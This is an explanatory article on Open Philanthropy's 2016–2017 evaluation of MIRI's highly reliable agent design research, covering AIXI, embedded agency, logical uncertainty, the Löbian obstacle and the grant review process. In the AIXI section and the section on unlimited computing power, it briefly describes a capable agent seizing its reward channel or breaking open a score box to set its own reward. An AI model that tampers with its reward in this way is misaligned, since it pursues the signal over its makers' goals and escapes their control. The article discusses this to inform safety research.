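# Open Philanthropy's 2016–2017 evaluation of MIRI's highly reliable agent design agenda

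## What was highly reliable agent design, and why did a funder want it reviewed?

Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) was a line of mathematical research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. MIRI wanted a complete, principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, and wanted it before anyone built a system powerful enough to do great harm. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of five pieces of this work and found it unimpressive, but still gave MIRI $500,000. In July 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his reasons for doubting HRAD. That October, Open Philanthropy increased the grant to $3.75 million over three years.

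HRAD produced theorems about idealized reasoners, some with more computing power than any machine will ever have. The funding question involved a disagreement between the two sides about whether such theorems would help anyone build a safe machine.

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy's account of the 2016 grant, the institute spent years mostly explaining the problem to other people by writing for the public, courting intellectuals and co-hosting a conference called the Singularity Summit. Singularity University acquired the conference in December 2012, and the institute changed its name to avoid being confused with the university, as MIRI (2013) explained. It turned to technical research the same year.

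*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) laid out the problems the researchers would work on, chosen because people could start on them at once and ordinary AI research would probably leave them alone. Part of the agenda dealt with machines that let their makers correct them, and part with getting the right goals into a machine. The largest part, HRAD, had the more basic aim of designing a machine that reliably pursues any goal at all, including in situations its programmers never imagined. HRAD had four topics.

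### An agent inside the world it predicts

Theorists already had a model of ideal prediction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. A predictor sees a stream of bits, one per turn, and must guess the next. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs (formally, all Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer). Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−n), where n is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program has about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. As bits arrive, the predictor discards every program whose output disagrees with them. The probability it gives to the next bit being 1 is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that print 1 next. After 01010101, the short program that prints 01 forever outweighs a longer one that breaks the pattern at the next bit.

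Solomonoff proved in 1978 that whenever a computable process generates the bits, the predictor's probabilities converge on the true ones. No computer can carry out the procedure, but it is hard to improve on as a definition of good prediction.

In 2000 Marcus Hutter added actions to this scheme with AIXI, an ideal agent that takes an action each turn and receives an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI uses the same weighted set of programs, now as hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions. It calculates the expected reward of every possible sequence of actions up to some horizon, then takes the first action of the best sequence. In theory, this solves the problem of learning to earn reward in any computable world.

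Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, accepted all this and asked what happens when the agent is part of the world it predicts. Solomonoff's predictor works because it is bigger than anything it predicts, which an agent inside the world cannot be. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) later described the difficulty this way: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Restricting the predictor to programs that run for at most *t* steps per turn doesn't solve the problem. To check all those programs, the predictor must itself run for more than *t* steps per turn, and so must any world that contains it. The predictor has ruled out every such world, so it assigns zero probability to its own existence.

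AIXI has the same problem, along with others. Soares imagined a box of ten prizes that lets each agent take one. An agent can crack the box and take all ten, but only by a very long computation, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer shows that the agent is too hot. Computing produces heat, so the reward depends on how hard the agent thinks. Hutter's setup can't represent that heat, because the agent affects the world only through its actions. Soares and Fallenstein also objected that AIXI maximizes a reward signal rather than anything out in the world. An agent that was extremely good at this would probably find a way to seize the channel through which the reward arrives.

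Hutter has since worked on the same gap himself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and does not suppose that the game is simulating him. They tried the most direct fix, having the agent model its own actions by the same rules as everything else, and proved that the agent can then fail to learn a very simple world in which each percept just repeats the previous action. This failure requires an adversary to choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose them itself. They credit MIRI's researchers with a better fix, from 2015, though it still assumes unlimited computation. So the inventor of AIXI largely agrees with MIRI's diagnosis. Dewey also agreed with most, maybe all, of MIRI's complaints about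 AIXI and Solomonoff induction, and his doubts were about other matters.

### Decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection

Decision theory is the study of how to choose the best available action. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the players are two copies of one deterministic program, they must make the same move, so either both cooperate or both betray. Ordinary causal reasoning still recommends betrayal, because neither copy can physically affect the other and each therefore treats the other's move as fixed. Both copies then betray and get the worse of the two possible outcomes.

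A better theory would account for the logical connection between the copies, but nobody could say exactly when such a connection holds. Soares and Fallenstein asked what to do about an opponent that runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or one that makes the same choice only 98 percent of the time. They thought this question had practical importance because an AI system would have to deal with others who predict it imperfectly but fairly well. Bárász and colleagues had made some progress in 2014 by building programs that read each other's code and choose their moves based on what they can prove about each other. Some of these programs cooperated in a single round without being exploitable.

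The agenda illustrates logical uncertainty with a box that has one chute going in, two coming out, and a Rube Goldberg machine inside. Someone drops in a ball. Ordinary probability theory can handle the uncertainty of a person who does not know which machine is in the box, but not that of a person who has the complete blueprint and still cannot work out where the ball will come out. The theory assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows the answer. A distant digit of pi is uncertain in the same way, because logic determines it but working it out takes too much computation. An agent in a world larger than itself faces this kind of uncertainty constantly, so MIRI thought that progress on the other topics depended on progress on logical uncertainty.

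Researchers usually approached the problem by assigning probabilities to sentences of arithmetic, one of which is true exactly when the ball leaves by the top chute. This was still hard, because a reasoner whose probabilities respected every logical implication would have to know all of those implications already. Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive set of starting probabilities in 2013, but Sawin and Demski showed the same year that no computer could even approximate it.

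Vingean reflection is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict anything smarter than they are. An AI system that rewrites its own code, or builds a successor, has to decide whether to trust the result. It cannot check what a smarter successor would do in every situation, because if it could predict all the successor's moves, the successor would be no smarter. Soares and Fallenstein compared a military drone, which engineers might verify obeys its rules of engagement, with an artificial commander running an entire war. The commander will come up with strategies that nobody listed in advance, so any assurance about it has to come from abstract reasoning. The obvious argument for a system to make is that its own reasoning is sound and its successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. In formal logic, that argument runs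 into Gödel's theorem that no sufficiently strong consistent system can prove its own consistency.

### Unlimited computing power first

MIRI deliberately chose topics that don't call for a program anyone could run. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), it said that it found its problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the task were much easier. For example, if a programmer had a computer the size of Jupiter and a goal with no moral subtlety, such as filling the universe with as much diamond as possible, what program should they write?

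Such a computer could do some tasks by brute force. To answer questions about pictures, it could run every program up to some length, keep those that fit the scores it has received so far, and give the answers they predict will score best. (The box that gives out the scores would have to be indestructible, or the best plan might be to break it open and set the score by hand.) The diamond task can't be solved this way, because there is no score to read. The computer has to find carbon atoms, each bonded to four others, in its own model of the world, and if that model is an opaque program that outputs sensory data, nothing in it is labeled as an atom. The computer also has to keep counting diamond correctly when it stops modeling atoms as basic and starts modeling protons, neutrons and electrons. In 2015 nobody could write a program that did this, for a computer of any size.

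MIRI concluded that most AI researchers, including those working on deep learning, were finding practical ways to do what they could already do in principle. MIRI had three researchers at the time, and they would work on the problems that no one could solve even in principle.

MIRI's favorite precedent was chess, and it hoped to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for that game. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must be a hoax. He was right, but he argued in part that no machine could play chess at all, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by laying out the tree of all possible moves and working back from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, and Deep Blue came forty-six years later. But practical chess programs approximate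 Shannon's method, and someone who knew only what Poe knew could not have begun to write one.

The chess example may make MIRI's argument look a little stronger than it is. The rules of chess were complete and everyone knew them, so Shannon could state the problem exactly before he solved it, whereas MIRI was still looking for the right statement of its problem. The argument relied heavily on the claim that problems found this way would help people build safer AI whatever its architecture turned out to be, and MIRI itself described that claim as controversial.

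### The basic case and Soares's amendment

Open Philanthropy spent more than a hundred hours drafting detailed explanations of why this work might be urgent, partly through conversations with MIRI. Dewey thought the drafts neither captured MIRI's views well nor persuaded his colleagues, so he used a simpler argument instead, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to step in once the system is capable enough.
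2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to leave the system catastrophically misaligned, meaning that it works toward ends its makers did not intend.
4. So designers need to understand deeply what they are doing, and the place to start is with that missing account.

The argument rests on the value of understanding a system that may fail in a way nobody thought of, not on any particular failure. MIRI liked to illustrate this with a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting circuit used the tracks on the board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If they had run the search on a simulated board with only the features that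 seemed relevant, no amount of testing would have shown them that this could happen.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, called Dewey's version a decent summary but rewrote step 3. He said that many mistakes that look small early in the design process make the resulting system extremely hard to align with what its operators intend. He compared them to the decision by C's designers, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero ("null") byte rather than store the text's length at the front. Without a record of the length, a carelessly written program can run past the end of the memory set aside for the text. The choice was still a major source of security holes decades later.

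Soares did not expect the code of an advanced AI system to be free of bugs, or proven safe, before it was worth running. If a careful team failed, he thought the most likely reasons were that it could not get the system to work at all, or that it could see the system was misaligned but could not find a fix in time. On that view, HRAD is more a way to avoid discovering too late that the design's foundations are wrong than a defense against one hidden slip that ends in catastrophe. That is easier to believe than the original step 3, but it makes the case depend on how much a team can repair late in development. C is an awkward example here, since programmers have been working around the problems with its strings for half a century.

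Soares also played down unforeseen dangers as a reason for the research. He said MIRI had specific kinds of failure in mind but did not match each research problem to one of them. It worked on logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will have to deal with it, and he expected people to need a broad understanding of that reasoning to keep it directed at the intended goal.

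### A funder without experts to ask

Open Philanthropy started as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), a month before Dewey published his doubts. It has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

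Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director in 2016, had already evaluated MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, while he was running GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it for funding. He thought advanced AI would more naturally take the form of a tool, like Google Maps, than of an agent with its own goals. He also distrusted any plan that relied entirely on a theory without experiments, and he expected the institute's theory to end up irrelevant.

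The argument continued in person in October 2013, when Karnofsky met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, joined the discussion. In the summary that MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt argued that statistical methods can be very robust and that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky answered that statistical guarantees about behavior that had only looked nice so far would not be enough. Steinhardt and Amodei, two of the four technical advisors who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, had already argued with MIRI about its approach three years earlier.

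By then Karnofsky had changed his mind about the risk, though not about the research. According to his account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he had assumed in 2012 that such an important topic must have experts, and that if they did not endorse MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. After moving to San Francisco and getting to know people who worked in AI, he came to think that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risk and had no concrete reasons for this. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made much the same case as MIRI. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it got a good deal of positive attention, and he found the criticisms weak. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, concluded that no academic field could count as "the locus of relevant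 expertise" on risks from advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy now took the danger seriously, and it could no longer judge MIRI, the group that had warned of it for longest, by the silence of academics. It also could not easily find anyone else to judge MIRI's work. MIRI belonged to the effective altruism community, a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can, and stood outside mainstream academia. Its work often fell between established subfields, and Open Philanthropy thought that few people clearly had the background to evaluate it. A computer science professor could say whether a theorem was new and difficult, but not necessarily whether it would make a powerful AI system any safer. Karnofsky thought the people who had considered that question most carefully were Bostrom and MIRI's own staff.

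## How was the 2016 review carried out?

Open Philanthropy judged MIRI's research mainly by having people read individual papers closely. Nick Beckstead, its program officer for scientific research, led the investigation, and Dewey did much of the work of evaluating the research agenda. MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous eighteen months that it thought particularly noteworthy, and Open Philanthropy listed them:

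1. Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), a conference paper about getting a proof-checking system to reason about proofs in its own logic.
2. Kosoy's *Optimal Predictors* (2015), an unfinished draft about what makes an estimate a good one when the exact answer costs too much to compute.
3. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, about how a program's probabilities for mathematical statements should settle over time.
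4. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, about learning to predict when the answers take longer and longer to arrive.
5. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, which MIRI had not yet written up.

All five papers came from the HRAD agenda. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper dealt with Vingean reflection and the rest with logical uncertainty, so the reviewers saw nothing about decision theory or about agents inside the world they predict. MIRI may have received less credit as a result. Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, wrote that he was "pretty sure" MIRI's decision theory was a very significant advance for philosophy. He based this mostly on conversations with a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated it.

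Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection of papers that favored newer staff, because it wanted to know whether one more researcher at MIRI would do valuable work. This made sense for a funder considering a grant of $1.5 million a year, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It also helped to exclude older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of the technical advisors who would review the papers. Open Philanthropy also reported that MIRI considered the five papers among its best recent results, though selecting for newer staff is somewhat different from selecting the best work. The sample of newer staff was also narrow, since Garrabrant was the first-named author on three of the five papers.

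### Who read what

Christiano's fellow advisors were Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, a machine learning researcher. Two of the four reviewed each of the first four items in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, and kept their names private. At least one of these reviewers was already working on how to make decisions with limited computing power, a problem close to MIRI's.

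| Item | External reviews | Internal reviews | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 1 | 2 | all 3 |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 2 | 2 | none |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 2 | 2 | 2 external, 1 internal |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 2 | 2 | 2 external, 1 internal |
| Logical induction | 0 | 2 (Dewey and Christiano) | none |

These counts give seven external reviews, but Open Philanthropy named eight external reviewers. Soares (2016) also gave the number as eight in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. Neither explained the difference.

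Open Philanthropy published nine of the reviews in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). It released external reviews only for the three completed papers, and three of the four advisors agreed to have theirs published anonymously. The reviews of *Optimal Predictors*, the paper that divided its reviewers most, are therefore not public.

*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* had only one external reviewer because Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone with the right background. Both advisors who reviewed it wrote that they were not well qualified to judge its technical quality, so Open Philanthropy had to rely almost entirely on the anonymous external reviewer for that judgment.

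### What the reviewers had to answer

Before the papers went out, Beckstead explained the plan in an email to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Soares later published. The external reviewers would assess how reasonable the arguments were and how new, difficult and significant the results were. Significance meant improving understanding of "reasoning under deductive limitations", the problem behind logical uncertainty, rather than reducing the risk from AI.

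Beckstead wanted only the technical advisors to judge how much progress the results made on MIRI's agenda, leaving aside their opinion of the agenda itself. They would then judge how much additional results of this kind would help with AI risk, this time taking the agenda's merits into account.

This division of labor was sensible, but it meant that Open Philanthropy had to rely on four advisors and its own staff to judge whether the research was worth doing for safety.

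Beckstead also asked MIRI to predict the reviews and to say which results Open Philanthropy should treat as informative. He invited Soares and Yudkowsky to tell him if the exercise looked like a waste of time and to suggest something better. Soares replied with probabilities for each of the four papers.

Open Philanthropy included sample answers in its form for external reviewers to help them describe how difficult a paper's work was. A reviewer might write that a graduate student in their department could make comparable progress in about a month, or that only a few people in the field could do it in six months. This is much better than asking for a score out of ten, but it didn't always work. One external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* left the question blank and the other could not judge, so Open Philanthropy got no outside estimate of how difficult the work in that paper was.

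On the advisors' form, comments on novelty, technical quality and difficulty were optional, and the heading for significance carried the words "most important". Each advisor had to:

- describe the obstacle to safe AI that MIRI thought the work might help overcome
- say whether that obstacle was real and important
- suppose that it was real, and say how far the paper went toward overcoming it
- consider whether other approaches or other people were better placed to overcome it
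- give the likeliest ways the work could turn out to be relevant, or irrelevant, to the safety of future machine learning systems
- compare the work with other approaches to safe AI, weighing both the chance that it would be relevant and how much it would matter if it were

This form usefully separates MIRI's premises from its results. An advisor who thought the problem was imaginary could still report that the paper had made progress on it, and a reader can see whether the advisor was objecting to the premises or the results.

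The advisors had to supply MIRI's reasons themselves because the papers contained little or nothing about safety. In the reviews that Open Philanthropy published, one advisor did not answer how MIRI connected *Inductive Coherence* to AI risk, saying that working it out would take a fair amount of extrapolation. The advisor who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* was not entirely sure which obstacles MIRI had in mind and offered some guesses. Soares found the guesses plausible but said they didn't capture his main reasons for caring about these problems. Perhaps MIRI should have attached a page to each paper explaining its purpose.

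A question on the form also referred to "future ML [machine learning] systems", although MIRI argued that its results would help whatever the architecture turned out to be. This wording made machine learning the default, but advisors could still answer that the work would matter if AI developed differently, and some did.

### Dewey's hours and the meeting

Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, especially how it related to making advanced AI safer and more reliable. He had many conversations with MIRI's staff along the way. Beckstead spoke with them about management, staffing and budget.

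When all the reviews were in, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the technical advisors met for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of the research. Open Philanthropy did not mention any external reviewers attending.

The advisors' reviews were not fully independent of each other. After talking to the other reviewers, the advisor who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* added a long passage describing a use for logical uncertainty that the advisor had not appreciated before. This is mildly encouraging about the process, since at least one advisor changed a review in MIRI's favor after hearing a better argument. But agreement among the advisors is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had never spoken.

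### A missing paper and a secret result

In his reply to Beckstead's email, Soares said he had been counting *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as one result. That left room in his top five for another paper, on the "grain of truth" problem, which the reviewers never received.

The grain of truth problem arises when agents learn about each other. Suppose each agent starts with a list of strategies the others might be following, and gives less weight to those that fit badly with what it sees. This can go wrong unless the list includes what the others are really doing, which is the grain of truth. But the others are learning too, and the best response to a whole list of possible strategies is usually more complicated than anything on the list. Solomonoff's predictor has much the same difficulty. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein described a large class of strategies that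 contains its own best responses, and presented it at a conference on uncertainty in AI.

Soares expected this paper to impress reviewers more than *Optimal Predictors* or *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*. He thought there was at least a 40 percent chance that an external reviewer would call it good, a higher figure than he gave any of the four papers that reviewers received. Open Philanthropy's account of the grant didn't explain why the paper was left out. It probably would have improved the reviewers' opinion of MIRI's technical ability. It seems less likely to have changed many minds about relevance, because its agents rely on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that no real computer could supply.

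Reviewing the two papers separately may have done more damage. Soares agreed with reviewers that neither was particularly compelling on its own. The pair interested MIRI because one paper gave a way to respect the logical relationships between mathematical claims, the other gave a way to learn from observed patterns, and the simplest methods for doing each seemed incompatible. Each review form covered only one paper, but one advisor learned of the apparent conflict from a MIRI blog post and thought it might be more interesting than the paper under review.

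MIRI's attempts to combine the two approaches led to logical induction, which it considered more impressive than its older work. MIRI had not written the result up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review. The external reviewers therefore read the work on each approach separately and never saw the combined result. Open Philanthropy was hardly to blame for that, though it could have waited a few months. MIRI was already discussing the result in public by the time Open Philanthropy announced the grant.

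### Four advisors with similar backgrounds

Wei Dai raised a different objection in 2017, in the discussion under Dewey's essay. Dai had been thinking about logical uncertainty for so long that one of the advisors believed MIRI's interest in it might have started with him. He had looked up who advised Open Philanthropy on its grants after someone remarked earlier in the discussion that researchers who share a paradigm may share its blind spots.

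Dai wrote that all four advisors on the MIRI grant either had a background in machine learning or now favored an approach to AI safety based on it. Open Philanthropy had also recently made a grant to OpenAI, an AI laboratory committed to machine learning, and Dai could find no comparable panel of likely critics, such as HRAD researchers, for that grant. Two of the four advisors, Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI. Dai thought this looked bad for a funder trying to avoid bias. Steinhardt and Amodei had also argued against MIRI's approach in person in 2013, though Dai did not mention it.

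Another advisor replied, speaking only for himself. Although he was critical of deep learning, he still thought the OpenAI grant was a pretty good idea. He couldn't think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and gradually moved toward machine learning. He agreed that Open Philanthropy's public explanation of the OpenAI grant didn't reflect well on it, but doubted that appointing HRAD researchers as advisors was the solution. He said Open Philanthropy already consulted MIRI's staff regularly.

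Christiano's history is a good answer to anyone who thinks the panel didn't understand MIRI, but a weaker answer to Dai's concern about a shared outlook. Open Philanthropy noted that Christiano had been thinking about these topics longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Knowing the research well may lead people to see more in it, or people who already see something in it may be more likely to get to know it well. One person's example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

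Dai answered with eight names from the Agent Foundations Forum, a website for discussing this kind of research: Armstrong, Demski, Kosoy, Benson-Tilsen, Eisenstat, Slepnev, Kramar and Mennen. Three of them would have been reviewing a batch that included their own work, since Kosoy wrote *Optimal Predictors*, Demski co-wrote *Inductive Coherence*, and Benson-Tilsen co-wrote the logical induction paper. Dai noted that Demski, Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat had joined MIRI since the grant. Open Philanthropy could easily have added one or two of the other four to the panel.

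Dewey defended the advisors as among the best-qualified outsiders to assess MIRI's work. He had interacted with them extensively and was fairly confident that their views came mostly from technical knowledge and "research taste". But researchers pick up much of their taste from the field they work in, so this doesn't really answer Dai's objection.

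## What did the paper on self-checking proof systems show, and do real AI systems need it?

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar of the University of Cambridge, examined Vingean reflection in a program that may replace itself only with a version it can prove safe. Gödel's theorem and a related one by Martin Löb limit what such a program can conclude from proofs in a system like its own.

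### The Löbian obstacle

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple program of this kind with two parts. A clever but untrusted suggester proposes an action, along with a proof that the action is at least as good as some default, such as doing nothing. A simple verifier checks the proof. The program takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default if it isn't. Anyone who believes that the proof system proves only true things can see that this program never does worse than the default.

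Now suppose the proposed action is to install a new version with the same two parts and an equally good default. The suggester would like to argue as follows:

1. The new version departs from its default only when it has a proof that the other action is at least as good.
2. Whatever has a proof is true.
3. So the new version never does worse than its default.

Step 1 only requires reading the new version's code. Step 2 is the problem, because the program must prove, within its own proof system, that any claim with a proof is true. Since 0 does not equal 1, this would imply that "0 = 1" has no proof, so the system would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent system of this strength can do that, and an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that any replacement is safe. Löb's theorem gives a stronger result, that the system can prove "if this claim has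 a proof, then it is true" only for claims it can already prove.

This is the Löbian obstacle. A program that relies on an ordinary proof system cannot use this argument to approve even an obviously safe change to itself.

Adding step 2 as an axiom leads to absurd behavior as well as inconsistency. Fallenstein and Soares imagined a program whose only goal is that a button eventually gets pressed. On each turn it can press the button or wait. With the axiom, it can prove that waiting is fine, because on the next turn it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, and either way the button gets pressed. The same argument works on every turn, so the program never presses the button. They called this the procrastination paradox. A program without the axiom can't prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. A good solution therefore has to remove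 the obstacle without bringing the paradox back.

The simplest fix is a stack of proof systems, each with an extra axiom that whatever the system below it proves is true. A program using system 7 can approve a successor using system 6, which can approve one using system 5. After seven rewrites, the program is using the bottom system and can't approve another successor this way.

### An operating system that must never overwrite one file

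Fallenstein and Kumar's example was an operating system that can install new versions of itself but must never overwrite a certain file. An easy way to ensure this is for the system to require a proof that each update will leave the file alone until the next replacement, and to check that the update's replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is unchanged. The designers then have to show only once, from outside the system, that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of those proofs are true.

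The problem gets harder if an update can also change the replacement mechanism, for example to install a faster proof checker. A proof that the update is safe must then cover every version the update might later install, and every version those might install in turn. The inference from "this has a proof" to "this is true" must hold again at every update.

### Building HOL inside HOL

HOL, short for higher-order logic, is a formal language for mathematics. The name also refers to a family of programs that check proofs written in that language. Kumar and other colleagues had already defined HOL's formulas and rules of proof as mathematical objects inside HOL itself. They had also proved that anything provable in this inner HOL is true under every interpretation that satisfies its axioms.

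That does not yet connect the inner logic to the outer one, because an inner proof is only an arrangement of symbols and the symbols could mean many things. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software to make the connection. Given a statement in outer HOL, it:

1. writes out the inner copy of the statement
2. constructs an interpretation in which each inner symbol means what its outer counterpart means, so that the inner word for "number" refers to a copy of the outer numbers
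3. proves that the inner copy is true under this interpretation exactly when the outer statement is true
4. concludes that if the inner copy has a proof, the outer statement is true.

The main program came to about 1,800 lines, with about 1,000 more lines of supporting proofs.

Gödel's theorem still applies, so the conclusion needs an extra assumption. The interpretation requires a collection of sets big enough to hold copies of everything the inner logic talks about, and HOL can't prove that such a collection exists. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, an assumption set theorists often study. Such a cardinal is an uncountably infinite size that can't be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by pooling a smaller number of smaller sets.

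But the inner proof can't use the assumption. For the inner proof to assume one inaccessible cardinal, the outer logic must assume two, one larger than the other. Trusting proofs that assume a tower of *n* inaccessible cardinals requires assuming a tower of *n* + 1. Each replacement therefore uses up a level, as with the stack of proof systems.

### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein gets around this with a technique called model polymorphism, which leaves the height of the tower unspecified. The operating system accepts an update only if it comes with a proof that, for every number *t*, if there is a tower of *t* inaccessible cardinals, then the update and its successors will leave the file alone through *t* further replacements.

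Suppose the tower has three levels. Reflection uses up one, so any update with the required proof is safe for two further replacements. Installing that update is itself a replacement, so the original system is safe for three. The same reasoning works for any height. Together with an ordinary proof that the original system leaves the file alone before any replacement, it proves the same claim about the original that the original requires for its updates. Each step removes a level from the tower but also leaves one fewer replacement to cover, so each new version can use the same argument about its own successors.

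The designers still have to assume that there are towers of every finite height. This follows if a Mahlo cardinal exists, which is a much stronger assumption but not an uncommon one in set theory.

Fallenstein and Kumar's prototype automatically proves the required reflection theorems for whatever safety property the user supplies. It doesn't include an operating system, and the file example was described but not implemented. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein worried that people who worked only on the theory would misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay. The two did run into difficulties that weren't obvious from the theory. The most important came from a feature of HOL that lets one definition apply to many types of object.

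### The external review and the follow-up project

The external reviewer knew of no earlier system that could support a tower of any height in a general-purpose logic of this kind. The reviewer called the results "an important milestone" toward analyzing systems with some understanding of themselves. Logicians already knew that this kind of layering was necessary and had used inaccessible cardinals for it. The reviewer thought the work was new in recognizing the connection to self-updating software and in building the first working machinery.

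The reviewer roughly estimated that 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately, because it requires both knowledge of mathematical logic and skill in building software. Someone with that background could probably finish the implementation in well under a year, though the design decisions were harder to predict. The reviewer also found the paper exceptionally well written. Soares had given only a 10 percent chance that an external reviewer would call it good.

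The reviewer noted that Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't used their method to verify any actual self-updating program, and that it might fail on a larger problem in ways that were hard to foresee. They had also defined what counts as a proof in inner HOL but, as far as the reviewer could tell, hadn't written a checker that could run inside HOL and check such proofs. A self-updating program would need one. Soares agreed with this assessment. The reviewer recommended a follow-up project on one specific piece of software, with a benefit that expert programmers could appreciate even if they had never used a proof assistant.

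Kumar and Fallenstein were already working on a follow-up with a $36,750 grant, which the Future of Life Institute describes in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*. They wanted to build an agent in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can inspect, build, destroy and reprogram one another. The agent would have the suggester and verifier described earlier and use model polymorphism to approve its successors.

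Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, reported writing a formal description of Botworld and part of a proof that the agent's design was correct. But each of the suggester's proofs had to include definitions of Botworld, the agent's goal and the machinery for model polymorphism, and the 2015 software's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. They estimated that the remaining work would take about four person-years, in addition to the more than 25 already spent on the tools they were using.

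Kumar later called the project a "massive undertaking" in an interview with Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*. He said the team had built much of the infrastructure and learned more about what a prototype agent would require, but he did not report a finished agent. The external reviewer was right to worry about scale, and the project at least achieved Fallenstein's aim of finding out how far the theory was from working software.

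### The advisors' doubts

Both technical advisors who reviewed the paper thought it made progress on the problem it addressed. One liked the file example and called the work "a meaningful step forward", but also wanted a survey of other ways to solve the problem. The other said it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. However, neither thought a practical AI system was likely to face the obstacle.

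The second advisor expected AI systems to be heuristic reasoners that would use logic where it helped but would not work mainly by proving theorems. AI based on theorem proving would probably take much longer to arrive, which would make the problem less urgent. There also seemed to be easier ways to avoid the problem. Designers could allow a fixed number of generations by adding enough axioms at the start, or divide the system into modules and let it improve some of them as long as those modules kept certain fairly weak properties. This advisor rated the work "less promising than usual" as safety research.

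The first advisor rated it "fairly typical". To this advisor, its assumptions seemed moderately less plausible than those behind some other safety research, but if they held, the case that the work would matter was significantly stronger. The advisor thought people could reasonably disagree, and agreed with Christiano's essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*.

Christiano asked the reader to imagine an AI system that shares our values, estimates things as well as we do, and is deciding whether to build a successor. The system can estimate how well things will go if the successor exists, and by assumption it will do this as well as we would. It doesn't need a proof that everything its successor believes is true. People have no such proof about their own beliefs, and they trust their judgment as far as experience has shown it to be reliable.

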